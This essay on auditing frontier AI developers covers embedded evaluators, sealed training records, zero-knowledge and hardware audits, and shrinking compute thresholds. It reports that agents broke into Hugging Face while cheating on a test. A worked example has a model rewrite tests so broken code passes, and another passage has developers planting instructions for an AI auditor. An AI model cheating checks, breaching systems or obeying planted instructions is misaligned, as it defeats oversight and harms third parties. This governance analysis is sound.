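Sycophancy, a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear, is one example. An auditor might want to know whether a model changes its answers once a user reveals that they are conservative or liberal. An auditor who sees only outputs can collect examples, but one with access to the model's internals can also train a classifier to guess the user's politics from the activity inside the network. If the classifier can't do it, the model probably isn't holding the information it would need to pander to the user, which is stronger evidence than outputs alone could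 provide.

Further training is useful for a similar reason. Researchers have almost entirely undone a model's safety training with a small number of harmful examples, so an auditor who is allowed to fine-tune a model can find out what it would still do for someone who wanted to misuse it. Access to data has also helped researchers find child abuse material that others had overlooked in widely used training sets.

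Casper and colleagues surveyed existing research, much of it on open models and image systems. They did not have auditors with different kinds of access examine the same frontier model, which would be the most direct test of their claim. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, reach a similar view by sorting the available techniques by the access each needs. They liken outputs-only testing to doing biology without a microscope.

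Recent audits give some evidence for letting regulators look beyond the rule. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, has done several for Anthropic and OpenAI. When it reviewed Anthropic's pilot risk report in 2025, the company supplied internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. In May 2026, METR reviewed the part of a later Anthropic report that dealt with AI speeding up AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR 2026). METR objected to the sample size, question granularity and framing of a survey that Anthropic had cited about the use of its model. Testing the model's outputs would not have exposed these problems, because they lay in the company's reasoning, and a regulator could not easily have written a predicate for them.

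METR had less to work with in June 2026, when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). It had remote access to the model, could read its raw chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers), and received answers to a questionnaire. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published.

Regulators can also get more material than a small team can handle. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had a total of six days on site and so many records that they had to hand much of the analysis to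 AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, later wrote that the agents' results were "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

### Embedded evaluators since September 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with the kind of access employees have. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, pledged to do the same. Tlaie and Farrell had described on-site evaluation in March 2025 as "the preferred but currently unfeasible format", but nineteen months later METR had desks at Anthropic.

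Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) explains why the company lets evaluators see sensitive safety information and publish their conclusions. Some of this information could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". Anthropic says it aims to close the gap between its own understanding of its systems and the evaluators' understanding.

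Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They could not access customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing what they cover. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that the company encouraged staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks, and compared the arrangement to the resident inspectors that regulators place in the largest banks.

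Other evaluators have less access or independence. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needs permission to publish. Accenture, the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named, already runs a joint business group with the company. According to Tom's Guide, a group of evaluators had opposed this kind of commercial tie in an open letter.

METR published the first result of its work at Anthropic on 5 November, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". According to METR, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information in the post. This seems to conflict with the narrowly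 defined redactions reported in October, unless the assessment ran on separate terms. METR also reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to read it.

Readers of the assessment are therefore a little like a regulator with a zero-knowledge proof, because they get a conclusion without the evidence behind it. But the regulator could check the mathematics, while these readers have to trust METR's judgement. METR's team could probably have told runs A, B and C apart very quickly, but a government official reading the published version might not be able to.

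OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, one of its stated reasons for giving outsiders access was to let them "uncover failures we may not have anticipated". That is nearly the definition of regulatory discovery, but the agreements are narrower than the quotation suggests.

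| Assessor | Subject of the assessment | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI approves which staff they may speak with |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | That run only, in the first phase |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about models used only inside the company |
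| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs by examining model internals | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the newsletter writer thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall well short of Altman's pledge. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, made a related complaint in an NPR report carried by Head Topics, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). No assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and she thinks outsiders find their blind spots by talking with staff. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

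Apollo Research secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, including questions it could not assess. Casper and colleagues asked for this in 2024, because readers can't interpret an audit without knowing what the auditor could see. They also warned that developers have strong incentives to limit access unless the law requires it, and that early habits tend to become permanent. The OpenAI terms fit that warning. No law requires either company to go further, and the people with access work for nonprofits and private firms rather than a regulator.

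### Where looking should stop

The obvious objection is that a search without a stated question has no clear stopping point. A developer under a compute limit knows exactly what it has to show, but an evaluator looking for whatever might matter can always ask for more files.

Hadfield's register answers part of this by separating the power to demand information from the power to regulate conduct. Developers would only have to disclose, and officials alarmed by a disclosure would normally still have to make a rule in the usual way. The separation isn't complete, because the government could also suspend a model's registration if a serious enough risk appeared, and commercial buyers could not lawfully use an unregistered model.

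Casper and colleagues would restrict how auditors inspect a model. In one arrangement, an auditor gets full access to mock versions of the model and its data, uses them to write tests, and submits the tests to be run on the real versions. Auditors who need more access could work in a secure room at the developer's site, much as international inspectors visit nuclear facilities. Like financial auditors, they would have to follow rules on confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A developer that thought a request went too far could object and have the dispute adjudicated.

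Most of these safeguards control what information leaves the site. Only the adjudicator limits what an auditor may ask for, and an adjudicator needs a standard to judge by. Financial auditors have had common standards for years. For AI audits, the natural candidate is "relevant to serious harm", but almost anything about a training run might turn out to meet that standard.

In practice, Anthropic and OpenAI set different kinds of limits on what assessors could examine. Anthropic listed what METR may not see and left much of the rest open, so METR can find things nobody thought to list, though it could miss a danger in the model's architecture. OpenAI agreed with each assessor beforehand on what to examine. That gives the search a firm limit, but it has the same weakness as a predicate, on a larger scale, because it can miss problems outside the agreed scope. METR can set its own priorities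 within OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, but this phase of the assessment would not cover a problem in a smaller run.

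## The case for sealed records opened in stages

Anthropic and OpenAI both had to decide what outside assessors could examine before the assessors had seen anything. A sealed record lets a regulator postpone that decision. The developer logs the whole run as it happens and publishes commitments to the log. The regulator first receives these commitments and confirmation that the run passed the current rule. If an agreed event or measurement (a trigger) gives the regulator reason to look further, it chooses its questions then, and the developer must answer them from the log.

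Supporters of this view partly agree with each of the other two. They want most of the log to stay closed for good, but they doubt that anyone can write down every useful question beforehand. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose building checks into AI chips, and admit that a complete list of worrying capabilities will probably be hard to draw up in advance.

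A regulator's late questions are only useful if the developer committed to the answers early. Suppose a regulator realises in 2028 that it should have asked in 2026 how much compute a developer used for reinforcement learning. If it only has a record that the developer passed, it must ask for the figure and trust the reply. If the developer committed to the figure in 2026, the regulator can check the reply against that commitment. The figure could still be wrong, but the developer can't have adjusted it to suit the question.

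Nobody has built such a system for a frontier training run. Researchers have designed parts of one, and a few of the parts work at small scale.

### Choosing the question after the commitment

With ZkAudit, auditors can choose their questions after the developer has committed to its data and model. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, describe the steps:

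1. The developer commits to every item in its training data and publishes the commitments in sorted order.
2. A public source of random numbers fixes the order in which the model trains on the items. Otherwise a developer could choose an order that secretly changes how the model behaves on particular inputs.
3. The developer trains the model. For each batch it produces a zero-knowledge proof that it updated the parameters correctly, and at the end it commits to the finished parameters.
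4. At any later time, an auditor sends a function F, which can be any program that takes the data and the parameters as inputs. The developer runs F in private and publishes the output, with a proof that it ran F on the data and parameters it committed to.

Nobody needs to have thought of F when the training took place. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tried several functions. To look for copyrighted pictures, F compared each of 1,020 training photographs of flowers with a copyright holder's image, at a total cost of $108. For a film recommender, F estimated whether the service was ranking a given title lower than its own model would. An estimate within 5 percentage points took 600 random samples and cost $0.42, and one within 1 point took 14,979 samples and cost $10.59. These sample sizes follow from Hoeffding's inequality at 95 percent confidence, where ε is the permitted error:

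n ≥ ln(1/0.05) / (2ε²) ≈ 1.498 / ε²

An estimate five times as precise needs 25 times as many samples. The most expensive audit cost $8,456 and involved training the recommender twice, with one thing changed, to measure the effect of that change.

These models are tiny by current standards. The recommender covered 6,040 users and 3,706 films, and proving one training step on a single image took up to 328 seconds. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* still describes proofs of training as prototypes. Auditors using *zkLLMPoT*, which leaves the private training data out of the proof, can also choose their questions late, but they can ask only about how the finished model behaves, not what it learned from.

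Other gaps would remain at any scale. The auditor learns the model's architecture, and a valid proof does not protect against harmful examples planted in the data. The developer can also decline an audit function F that reveals too much, such as one that prints the training data. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues expect such refusals, so somebody has to decide which functions are reasonable, and cryptography does not help with that decision.

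### Capturing evidence now and evaluating it later

In *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute separates the equipment that collects evidence from the equipment that examines it. His principle is "capture everything, challenge and audit random samples after". The design is for rival states that assume the worst about each other's hardware.

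A network tap sits on the link between a group of AI servers and the rest of the data centre. It hashes groups of data packets without interpreting their contents, and nobody can reprogram it. An optical splitter sends the same stream of hashes to the regulator and the developer. The developer recomputes the hashes from its own copy of the traffic to confirm that the tap sent nothing else. The developer also keeps the underlying data and writes a manifest, a list of which hashes belong to which request or file.

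The examination can happen at any time while the data exists:

1. The regulator picks hashes at random and sends its choice into a closed facility at the developer's data centre, over a link that carries signals in one direction only.
2. The developer supplies the data behind those hashes.
3. Three small computer clusters check the data against the hashes and repeat the computation. The developer trusts one cluster, the regulator trusts another, and a third party trusts the last.
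4. Each cluster runs screening software, which might check whether the chips were training a model or serving users, and whether the model was on an approved list.
5. The clusters compare verdicts. If they agree, the facility releases a short result to both sides.

If the data is missing or doesn't match its hash, the developer fails the check, which removes most of the incentive to delete embarrassing entries. If the repeated computation gives a different output, either the developer described the work wrongly or something broke, and someone has to find out which. If the clusters' results differ, nothing leaves the facility until someone investigates.

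Because the tap is simple, all the judgement happens in the software at the facility, which the regulator can replace. Cankaya points out that a regulator could re-examine old records with newer programs. A developer trying to hide something would have to guess what programs written years later might detect. This is an advantage over a predicate, which a developer can read before training.

Random checks are good at finding violations that recur across many records. By the same arithmetic as in the June 2026 protocol, 3,000 checks have a 95 percent chance of catching a violation that affects one record in a thousand, but they would almost certainly miss a single bad record among millions.

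Some of this equipment is in use elsewhere. Cankaya cites the stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse, which taps, timestamps and stores its network traffic in Frankfurt, where EU trading rules require timestamped evidence. His design is a working draft, and some of its components do not exist yet, including a hardwired device to remove hidden signals from network traffic.

### Opening one item and leaving the rest closed

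Selective disclosure means opening one committed item without opening the others. A Merkle tree provides most of this capability, as in the June 2026 protocol.

A plain hash doesn't hide an item that has few possible values. If an entry is either "yes" or "no", anyone can hash both words and see which one matches. The signer in *PCM* (2026), a protocol for messages between AI agents, mixes a fresh 32-byte random number, called a salt, into each commitment so that nobody can confirm a guess without the salt. To open an item, its holder hands over the value and the salt, and the checker recomputes the commitment and compares it with the original.

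*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) applies the same idea to logs of what AI agents do. The log contains only hashes and basic structure. The operator encrypts the contents separately, with a different key for each event. An auditor investigating three events out of a thousand gets three keys, decrypts those events and checks them against the tree. *Mandato* (2026) describes a system for recording which agent actions a person has authorised. Its log holds commitments in place of sensitive values, so the log's keeper doesn't have to store personal data in bulk. If a qualified provider also seals the log's checkpoints, EU law presumes that nobody has altered them, which could help in a dispute.

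All three designs deal with small records, and parts of a training run are small records too. For run C, the small model that learned from a larger model's outputs, the developer could open only the entry that lists its data sources. The regulator would then see why the low FLOP count was misleading.

But the regulator has to know which entry to ask for. If every entry were an unlabelled hash, the developer could pick a harmless one to open. The log therefore needs visible labels, such as those in Cankaya's manifest, and these reveal information even if nobody opens an entry. A competitor who saw "Reinforcement learning, stage 4" would learn that there were at least four stages.

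### Hardware rules that people can update

Petrie and colleagues propose putting a small "guarantee processor" next to each AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. All data entering or leaving the chip passes through this processor, which can sign claims about what the chip did. The processors can combine their claims to certify that a model took less than X FLOP to train without disclosing the exact number. They can also enforce rules, for instance by refusing to continue a large run that lacks a required safety feature. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) adds that the enclosure should be able to disable the chip permanently if someone tries to break in.

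Because the rules are software, the chip's owner or a quorum of states could change them, depending on the arrangement. Each processor would have to install an update regularly, perhaps every three months, or it would block its chip from running. If regulators decided in January that reinforcement learning needed its own compute count, every working chip could be counting that compute separately by April.

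A new rule of this kind covers only what chips do after the update. It can't show how a developer trained last year's model unless the chips were already keeping a log. Regulators who want to ask about past runs would still need a sealed record.

Cankaya disagrees with Petrie and colleagues about whether rival states could trust the same chip. Cankaya wants researchers to give work on such chips much lower priority. He cites an experiment in which researchers hid a back door by altering the trace chemicals in a chip's silicon, without changing its layout. He also notes that arms control researchers tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust and managed only very simple devices. Petrie and colleagues would publish the full design and let all parties monitor the supply chain. They are confident that some version is feasible, but accept that early versions may be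 less secure. As with attestation, Cankaya's objection is weaker within one country.

### One run on the escalation ladder

An odd result, such as a hash that fails to match, could be due to cheating, a hardware fault or a mistake in the checking software. Cankaya warns that an agreement would soon collapse if one side treated every fault as a violation, and would deter nobody if cheats could blame every violation on a fault. Baker and colleagues suggest increasingly forceful responses: requests for clarification, a focused investigation, more intrusive checks, precautionary pauses and partial penalties.

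They wrote this list for cases where the evidence doesn't settle whether someone broke a rule. Run B broke none. It used 8 × 10^25 FLOP, 3 × 10^25 on pre-training and 5 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, which is under a limit of 10^26. So suppose the law also sets a trigger, such as several customers reporting the same serious fault. (Whether a trigger would go off when it should, and what powers a regulator would need, are separate problems.) Suppose too that the developer sealed its stage totals, its data sources and its reinforcement learning episodes, meaning each task, what the model did and the score it received.

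Six months after release, three software companies report that when asked to repair a program, the model sometimes rewrote the tests so that the broken code would pass. At this point the regulator has a passing result and a set of commitments.

The regulator starts by asking for clarification. The developer explains in a letter how it trained the model to write code, and opens the entry for its reinforcement learning compute. The regulator sees one number, 5 × 10^25, and checks it against the commitment. Because it knows the total was under the limit, it can also work out that all the other stages together took less than 5 × 10^25. Nobody else sees anything. Many cases would probably end here. Baker and colleagues cite arms control research that found a permanent commission useful for settling such questions.

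If the letter isn't convincing, the regulator opens a focused investigation, applying its usual methods more intensively to one area. For example, it might sample 300 episodes instead of its usual 20. A program in the closed facility looks for episodes in which the model edited a test and still got a high score, and finds 24. The regulator sees only the count, from which it can estimate that between about 5 and 12 percent of all episodes have the problem. The developer sees which episodes it had to supply, so it may guess what the regulator is worried about.

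The next stage gives up some confidentiality. Baker and colleagues would let the tests output more information and let more people inspect the records directly, starting with the developer's own staff. For run B, the facility could release a few kilobytes describing the 24 episodes. The engineers who designed the scoring could then read the episodes and sign an explanation. If doubts remained, two officials could read the same episodes in a room at the developer's site. They would see the tasks, the model's actions and the scores, but not the parameters, the pre-training data or any other episode. In the most serious cases, officials might inspect the code.

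Meanwhile the developer may already be training a successor with the same scoring system. Baker and colleagues say that in extreme cases the verifier could demand that some or all of the developer's computing clusters shut down while it investigates. Here it might ask the developer to halt only the successor's training run. Nobody sees more of the record at this stage, but the regulator gains assurance that the suspected problem isn't growing on the machines it knows about. The halt could be very expensive for the developer.

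When a case stays ambiguous, the enforcer imposes a partial penalty, either by charging part of the full amount or by charging all of it with some probability. This is meant to stop a developer from carrying out a serious violation as a string of small deniable ones. If a regulator were 30 percent sure of each of ten suspected violations, the developer would pay nothing if only proven violations were punished, but would pay three full penalties if the regulator charged 30 percent of the penalty each time. A penalty for run B would be hard to justify unless the developer had misdescribed its training in the letter, since the training itself was legal.

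### What the record can miss, leak and cost

A regulator can't open records that the developer never made. ZkAudit covers one dataset and one finished model, so an auditor couldn't use it to find out how many earlier attempts the developer had abandoned. Cankaya puts his taps on the servers' outside link because it carries readable material, such as prompts, answers and files. Traffic between chips during training is much heavier and is mostly arrays of numbers. He expects that monitoring it would require either a boundary around the whole training cluster or taps that sample the traffic at random, and it isn't yet known whether those taps would work.

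Supporters can reply that developers should log raw material as well as summaries. A developer that keeps every episode, rather than only the average score, can later calculate figures that nobody had thought of. But the raw material still has to include the right information. METR's complaint about the staff survey in Anthropic's risk report concerned how the company had framed its questions, and no log of a training run would contain that information.

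Every answer also gives something away. Rowstron (2026), in *Agentic Witnessing*, suggests a budget. In his system a language model inside a secure enclave reads a developer's private files and gives the outside verifier one of four answers: true, false, unsure or error. Four possible answers carry at most log2(4) = 2 bits, so a session of 40 questions can leak at most

40 × 2 = 80 bits

One session could leak 80 bits, which is far too few to copy a model's parameters or even a 256-bit encryption key. But four sessions could leak 320 bits, so the limit has to cover the number of sessions as well as the number of questions.

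A limit on bits is only a rough protection, because some bits are worth far more than others. Five yes-or-no answers can place the share of compute that went to reinforcement learning within about 3 percentage points, and a competitor might pay well for that. Cankaya also describes a leak that doesn't depend on the answers. If someone rigs their equipment to cause a fault, the fault can carry one bit to the regulator, so both sides need to agree on how many faults will trigger an investigation. The escalation ladder at least requires the regulator to give a reason before it gets a larger bit budget.

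Baker and colleagues estimate that storing a model's usage data for a month costs around 0.01 percent as much as processing it, because large models process data so slowly. A widely used AI chip running a model with 70 billion parameters processes about 57 kilobytes a second, while an ordinary drive can write 7 gigabytes a second.

Snapshots of a large model in training would cost more to store. The earlier figure of 81 petabytes for a model with 405 billion parameters assumes a run of 100,000 steps, and a longer run would need proportionally more. At the price Baker and colleagues use, $90 for two terabytes, the drives for 81 petabytes would cost about $3.6 million. Keeping only every hundredth snapshot would cut this to about $36,000, but the developer would then have to recreate the steps in between exactly.

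Privacy may be a bigger obstacle than money. Logs of what users typed can contain medical details or state secrets, and Baker and colleagues suggest keeping such data for a short time, perhaps days. That would be useless for a question that comes up a year later. Another of their suggestions fits better. The regulator picks items at random from the hashes, and the developer keeps only those items. A sample of 3,000 would still have a 95 percent chance of including at least one example of anything that occurs in a thousandth of the data. It is less certain that a later investigator would recognise the example.

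Finally, someone must hold the keys, and in *Agent Flight Recorder* the operator derives each event's key from a master key that covers a period of time. If a court orders the operator to hand over the master key, the auditor can open every event in that period. The design limits what the auditor sees only while the operator and auditor cooperate.

One option is to divide the power to open a record among several people. *VeilAudit* (2025) does this for audits of blockchain transactions. An auditor submits a case with evidence, and each member of a committee votes. If enough approve, they combine their partial decryptions to reveal the identities behind the suspicious accounts, and the system records who approved and when. If five of seven votes were needed to open an AI developer's record, five members would have to collude to open it improperly, but any three could block a proper request.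 Developers would therefore want a higher threshold than regulators would.

Cankaya avoids the need for a committee by leaving the data with the developer. The regulator can't force the developer to open anything, but a refusal counts as a failed check. That works as long as the developer minds failing. A company that has gone bankrupt, or that fears the contents more than the penalty, might not. A committee could open the record anyway, but a thief could then steal it or a government could seize it.

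Updatable chips raise a similar question, because whoever can change their rules can make them report more or stop working. Baker and colleagues recommend requiring approval from several parties for any enforcement carried out through verification equipment.

### Fixed tests and open-ended examiners

Once the facility has the data, the regulator can run a fixed test there, use an AI examiner or send in people.

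*Attestable Audit* (2026) shows how a fixed test might work. Existing audit tools run on a developer's private code inside a secure enclave, and the hardware signs a certificate that identifies the tool, its settings and the code. Every developer can face the same test, and an outsider can confirm which tool ran. But a clean certificate is evidence about only one audit with one set of settings, and a developer could run many audits and show only the ones it passed. The regulator should therefore specify the required audits beforehand, which brings back part of the problem with predicates.

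Rowstron argues that fixed proofs suit exact mathematical claims but fail on questions such as whether a program does what its documentation describes. In his system, the verifier is also an AI agent. It starts with a broad question, breaks it into narrow ones and chooses each one based on the last answer. The auditor in the enclave can list, search and read the private files up to about 50 times per question.

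He tested this on 21 published research papers and their code, treating the code as private. When he gave the verifier the correct paper, it usually concluded that the code implemented the paper and supported its results. Five answers differed, and he judged them correct after inspecting them. When he swapped in the wrong paper, it answered no all 42 times. Each audit took about 20 to 85 minutes. In a trial on his own project, the system flagged that his draft described question limits that he hadn't yet programmed.

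Judgements of quality were less stable. Three of the five questions asked whether the code was complete, how polished it was and whether its cryptography was correct. Swapping the papers should not have affected these answers, but 18 of the 63 (29 percent) changed when Rowstron did so. He gives the share as under 20 percent, which fits only if the 18 changes are divided by all 105 answers to the five questions. A developer that got a bad verdict on a question like these could reasonably ask for a second try.

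The experiment tested the auditor's judgement but did little to test its security. Rowstron emulated the enclave on an ordinary computer and sent the files to Google's Gemini model, an outside service. A model small enough to run inside the enclave would protect the files better but reason less well. He also can't stop a developer from planting instructions to the auditor in the developer's own files. The developer commits to every file before the audit begins and signs the record of what the auditor read. A successful trick would therefore leave lasting evidence, but someone would have to become suspicious and look for it.

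An AI auditor comes close to regulatory discovery because it can read everything, but it may answer only what the verifier asked. If it found something alarming while checking an unrelated point, it could not tell the verifier. Its full reasoning goes into a log that only the developer can decrypt. Allowing a fifth answer, meaning "there is something else here that you should ask about", could help. This would raise the limit on what 40 answers can disclose from 80 bits to about 93. The auditor would need some idea of what counts as alarming, and it might give this answer too often.

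People can notice things nobody told them to look for and explain what they found, but they also remember what they saw, and there are few of them. Cankaya expects a system like his to screen millions of pieces of work a day and wants to automate inspection wherever possible. On the ladder, officials read only 24 episodes, which a program had chosen because they matched a pattern someone had already described. If officials also read a few dozen episodes picked at random, they might find a problem the program wasn't written to catch, but they would see more of the developer's work.

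## How quickly compute rules go out of date

A compute threshold probably won't stay useful for decades, because developers keep finding ways to build the same abilities with fewer operations. They improve a model's design, clean up its training data or change how it learns. Researchers call this algorithmic progress and measure it by how much the compute needed for a fixed level of ability falls each year. If thresholds do go out of date this way, regulators will have more need of sealed records.

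### How fast the compute for a given ability falls

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) gives a range of 3 to 60 times a year in one sentence that cites three studies, without explaining there why they disagree so much. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and asks whether governments could still restrain AI development later if they decided to.

Much of the gap probably comes from how researchers define ability. In one of the three studies, Ho and colleagues (2024) used data on 231 language models. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, reproduces their chart, which plots each model's publication date and training compute against how well it predicts the next piece of text. Researchers can use such data to work out how many operations a model needed to reach a given prediction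 error, and how that number fell over time.

Prediction error follows pre-training compute closely, but it doesn't reflect much of what happens afterwards. Erben and colleagues note that post-training, the stage after pre-training, can greatly improve particular skills with fairly little compute. A researcher who scored finished models on mathematics or programming tests would count those gains, and would probably find that the compute needed to reach a given score falls faster. Some of that faster fall could be misleading, because developers may train their models to do well on popular tests. The researcher would also greatly overstate the improvement by counting only a small model's operations when that model learned from a larger one.

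Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, writes that the cost of training a model as capable as GPT-4 has fallen about fourfold each year, but this includes better chips as well as better algorithms. If chips give twice as many operations per dollar every two years, they account for a factor of about 1.4 a year. That leaves a factor of about 2.8 for algorithms, close to the bottom of Barnett's range.

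If an ability needs C0 operations today and the requirement falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years it needs

C(t) = C0 / g^t

The table starts with an ability that needs 10^25 FLOP today, the EU threshold. The middle column uses an arbitrary rate between the two estimates.

| Years from now | Falling 3 times a year | Falling 10 times a year | Falling 60 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
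| 0 | 10^25 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^23 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 10^23 | 2.8 × 10^21 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 10^22 | 4.6 × 10^19 |

From the second row on, a developer could build a model with this ability and truthfully prove that it used fewer than 10^25 operations. The regulator would see a passing result every year, even as the rule covered less and less.

In the earlier example, 10,000 chips took 23 days to reach 10^25 FLOP. Two years later, the same chips could reproduce the ability in about two and a half days at the slow rate, or in nine minutes at the fast one. At the fast rate, a single chip could do it in about 64 days, and a year after that in about 26 hours. The 26-hour figure is hard to believe, which is a good reason to doubt that progress could continue at 60 times a year for long. But even at the slow rate, the EU threshold would be nine times too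 high within two years if its purpose is to catch this ability.

The same formula gives the time until the compute an ability needs drops below a threshold. An ability that needs 10^26 FLOP today will need only 10^25 after ln(10)/ln(g) years, which is about 2.1 years at the slow rate and just under seven months at the fast one.

### Reasons to lower a limit and reasons to raise it

Barnett proposes lowering the threshold as the compute needed for dangerous models falls. A limit works only if dangerous models need large clusters that officials can watch, and if models below the limit are harmless. He expects unchecked progress would eventually make a limit useless, for example if someone could train a catastrophically dangerous model on one consumer graphics chip. He thinks governments that wanted to hold back AI for more than a few months would probably also have to restrict some research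 into more efficient training.

Erben and colleagues, by contrast, recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10^26, because they think the current one captures too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. They want to use compute to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, so that a regulator with limited staff can examine those properly. Training compute for notable models grew four- to fivefold each year between 2018 and 2024, so a threshold that follows the leading models has to grow too. One option they offer is to set it at a tenth of the largest known training run. They also point out that a dangerous ability may become less dangerous once people have built defences against it.

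If both thresholds start at 10^25, one tied to a fixed ability would fall to 1.1 × 10^24 after two years, even at the slow rate. One that grew with the leading models would rise to between 1.6 × 10^26 and 2.5 × 10^26, at least 140 times as high.

Whether a threshold should follow the most advanced models depends on the purpose of the rule. The EU Act defines "high impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so its threshold should probably follow them. But if lawmakers worry that a model could help someone make a pathogen, that danger remains when better models appear, and Barnett's approach makes more sense. A developer could prove compliance equally well with either kind of limit, but the regulator still has to know how far to move the threshold.

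Even the unit of compute can cause trouble, because the EU counts floating-point operations but chips can also do arithmetic on whole numbers. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, advise the EU to write just "operations".

### More compute at the time of use

Inference is the computation a finished model does each time somebody uses it. Ord calls increasing it, so that a model can reason for longer or make more attempts, "inference scaling", and he estimates its effect with a rule of thumb. Earlier studies found that ten times as much inference often improved performance as much as 3 to 10 times as much pre-training. In powers of ten, that is a gain of between 0.5 and 1, and Ord uses 0.7:

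effective powers of ten = powers of ten of pre-training + 0.7 × powers of ten of extra inference

If a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold, uses 10,000 times as much inference as usual, it gains four orders of magnitude of inference compute. At a factor of 0.7, these count as 2.8 orders of magnitude of training compute, so the model performs like one trained with 10^26.8, or about 6 × 10^26 FLOP. Ord rounds this to 10^27. A factor of 0.5 would give 10^26, and a factor of 1 would give 10^28. In all three cases the developer can prove that training compute stayed below 10^25 FLOP.

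The rule has limits. Ord notes that many techniques plateau, after which more inference brings no improvement. Extra inference also helps most on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, or tasks that would take a person a long time to think through. But in early 2025 he could already point to OpenAI's o3, which used 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model. Someone who cared about only a few tasks could afford to use far more compute than usual.

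Ord thinks that fixing this by counting inference as well would cause serious problems, because a training threshold applies to a model, while an inference threshold would depend on what each user does with it. The same model could be under the limit in one use and over it in another. He suggests a compromise in which the rule covers models above 10^26 FLOP of pre-training and also smaller ones, perhaps above 10^24, whose developers have trained them to benefit from long reasoning. He concedes that this makes the rule more complicated and the boundary less clear. A regulator would also need a pass-or-fail test for whether a run trains a model to benefit from long reasoning.

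Regulators could try to monitor inference directly. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari reviews 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict it, and finds that 15 already rely on technology that major companies have deployed commercially. None of the 20 would be adequate against a company that runs models with a state's resources behind it. Monitoring inference also affects ordinary users' privacy far more than monitoring a training run does. None of the three sets of compute rules he compares (the EU's, the revoked American executive order and Britain's voluntary approach) places any duty on inference.

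### Reinforcement learning after pre-training

Reinforcement learning compute is easier to count than inference compute because it is used before release. California's definition explicitly includes it, and the EU counts compute from all activities meant to improve a model's abilities before deployment. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, found it unclear whether even fine-tuning counted under the revoked US executive order.

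A model's total training compute may be reported correctly and still be hard to interpret. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5, released in August 2025, than for GPT-4.5, released about six months earlier. OpenAI has published neither figure. GPT-5 was nonetheless the more capable model, probably because OpenAI got more of its improvement from post-training. A regulator that saw only the two totals might think the company was scaling back. It would need to know how the compute was divided between training stages to see what had changed.

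An early sign of this shift came in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model called R1. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that about 20 percent of R1's compute went to post-training, while most developers had put nearly all of theirs into pre-training. They add that they would probably not have foreseen this a year earlier. R1 is now an old model, but its figures can test a rule still in use. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the Commission's test for a company that modified someone else's model is whether it used more than a third as much compute as the original took. If post-training was 20 percent of R1's total, it was 25 percent of the pre-training compute. A company that did all of R1's post-training on the same pre-trained model from another developer would therefore have stayed under a third.

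Some methods blur the line between inference and training. Ord describes how DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go:

1. A model looks at a position and suggests moves.
2. A search program consults the model thousands of times to look ahead, which makes it a much stronger player than the model alone.
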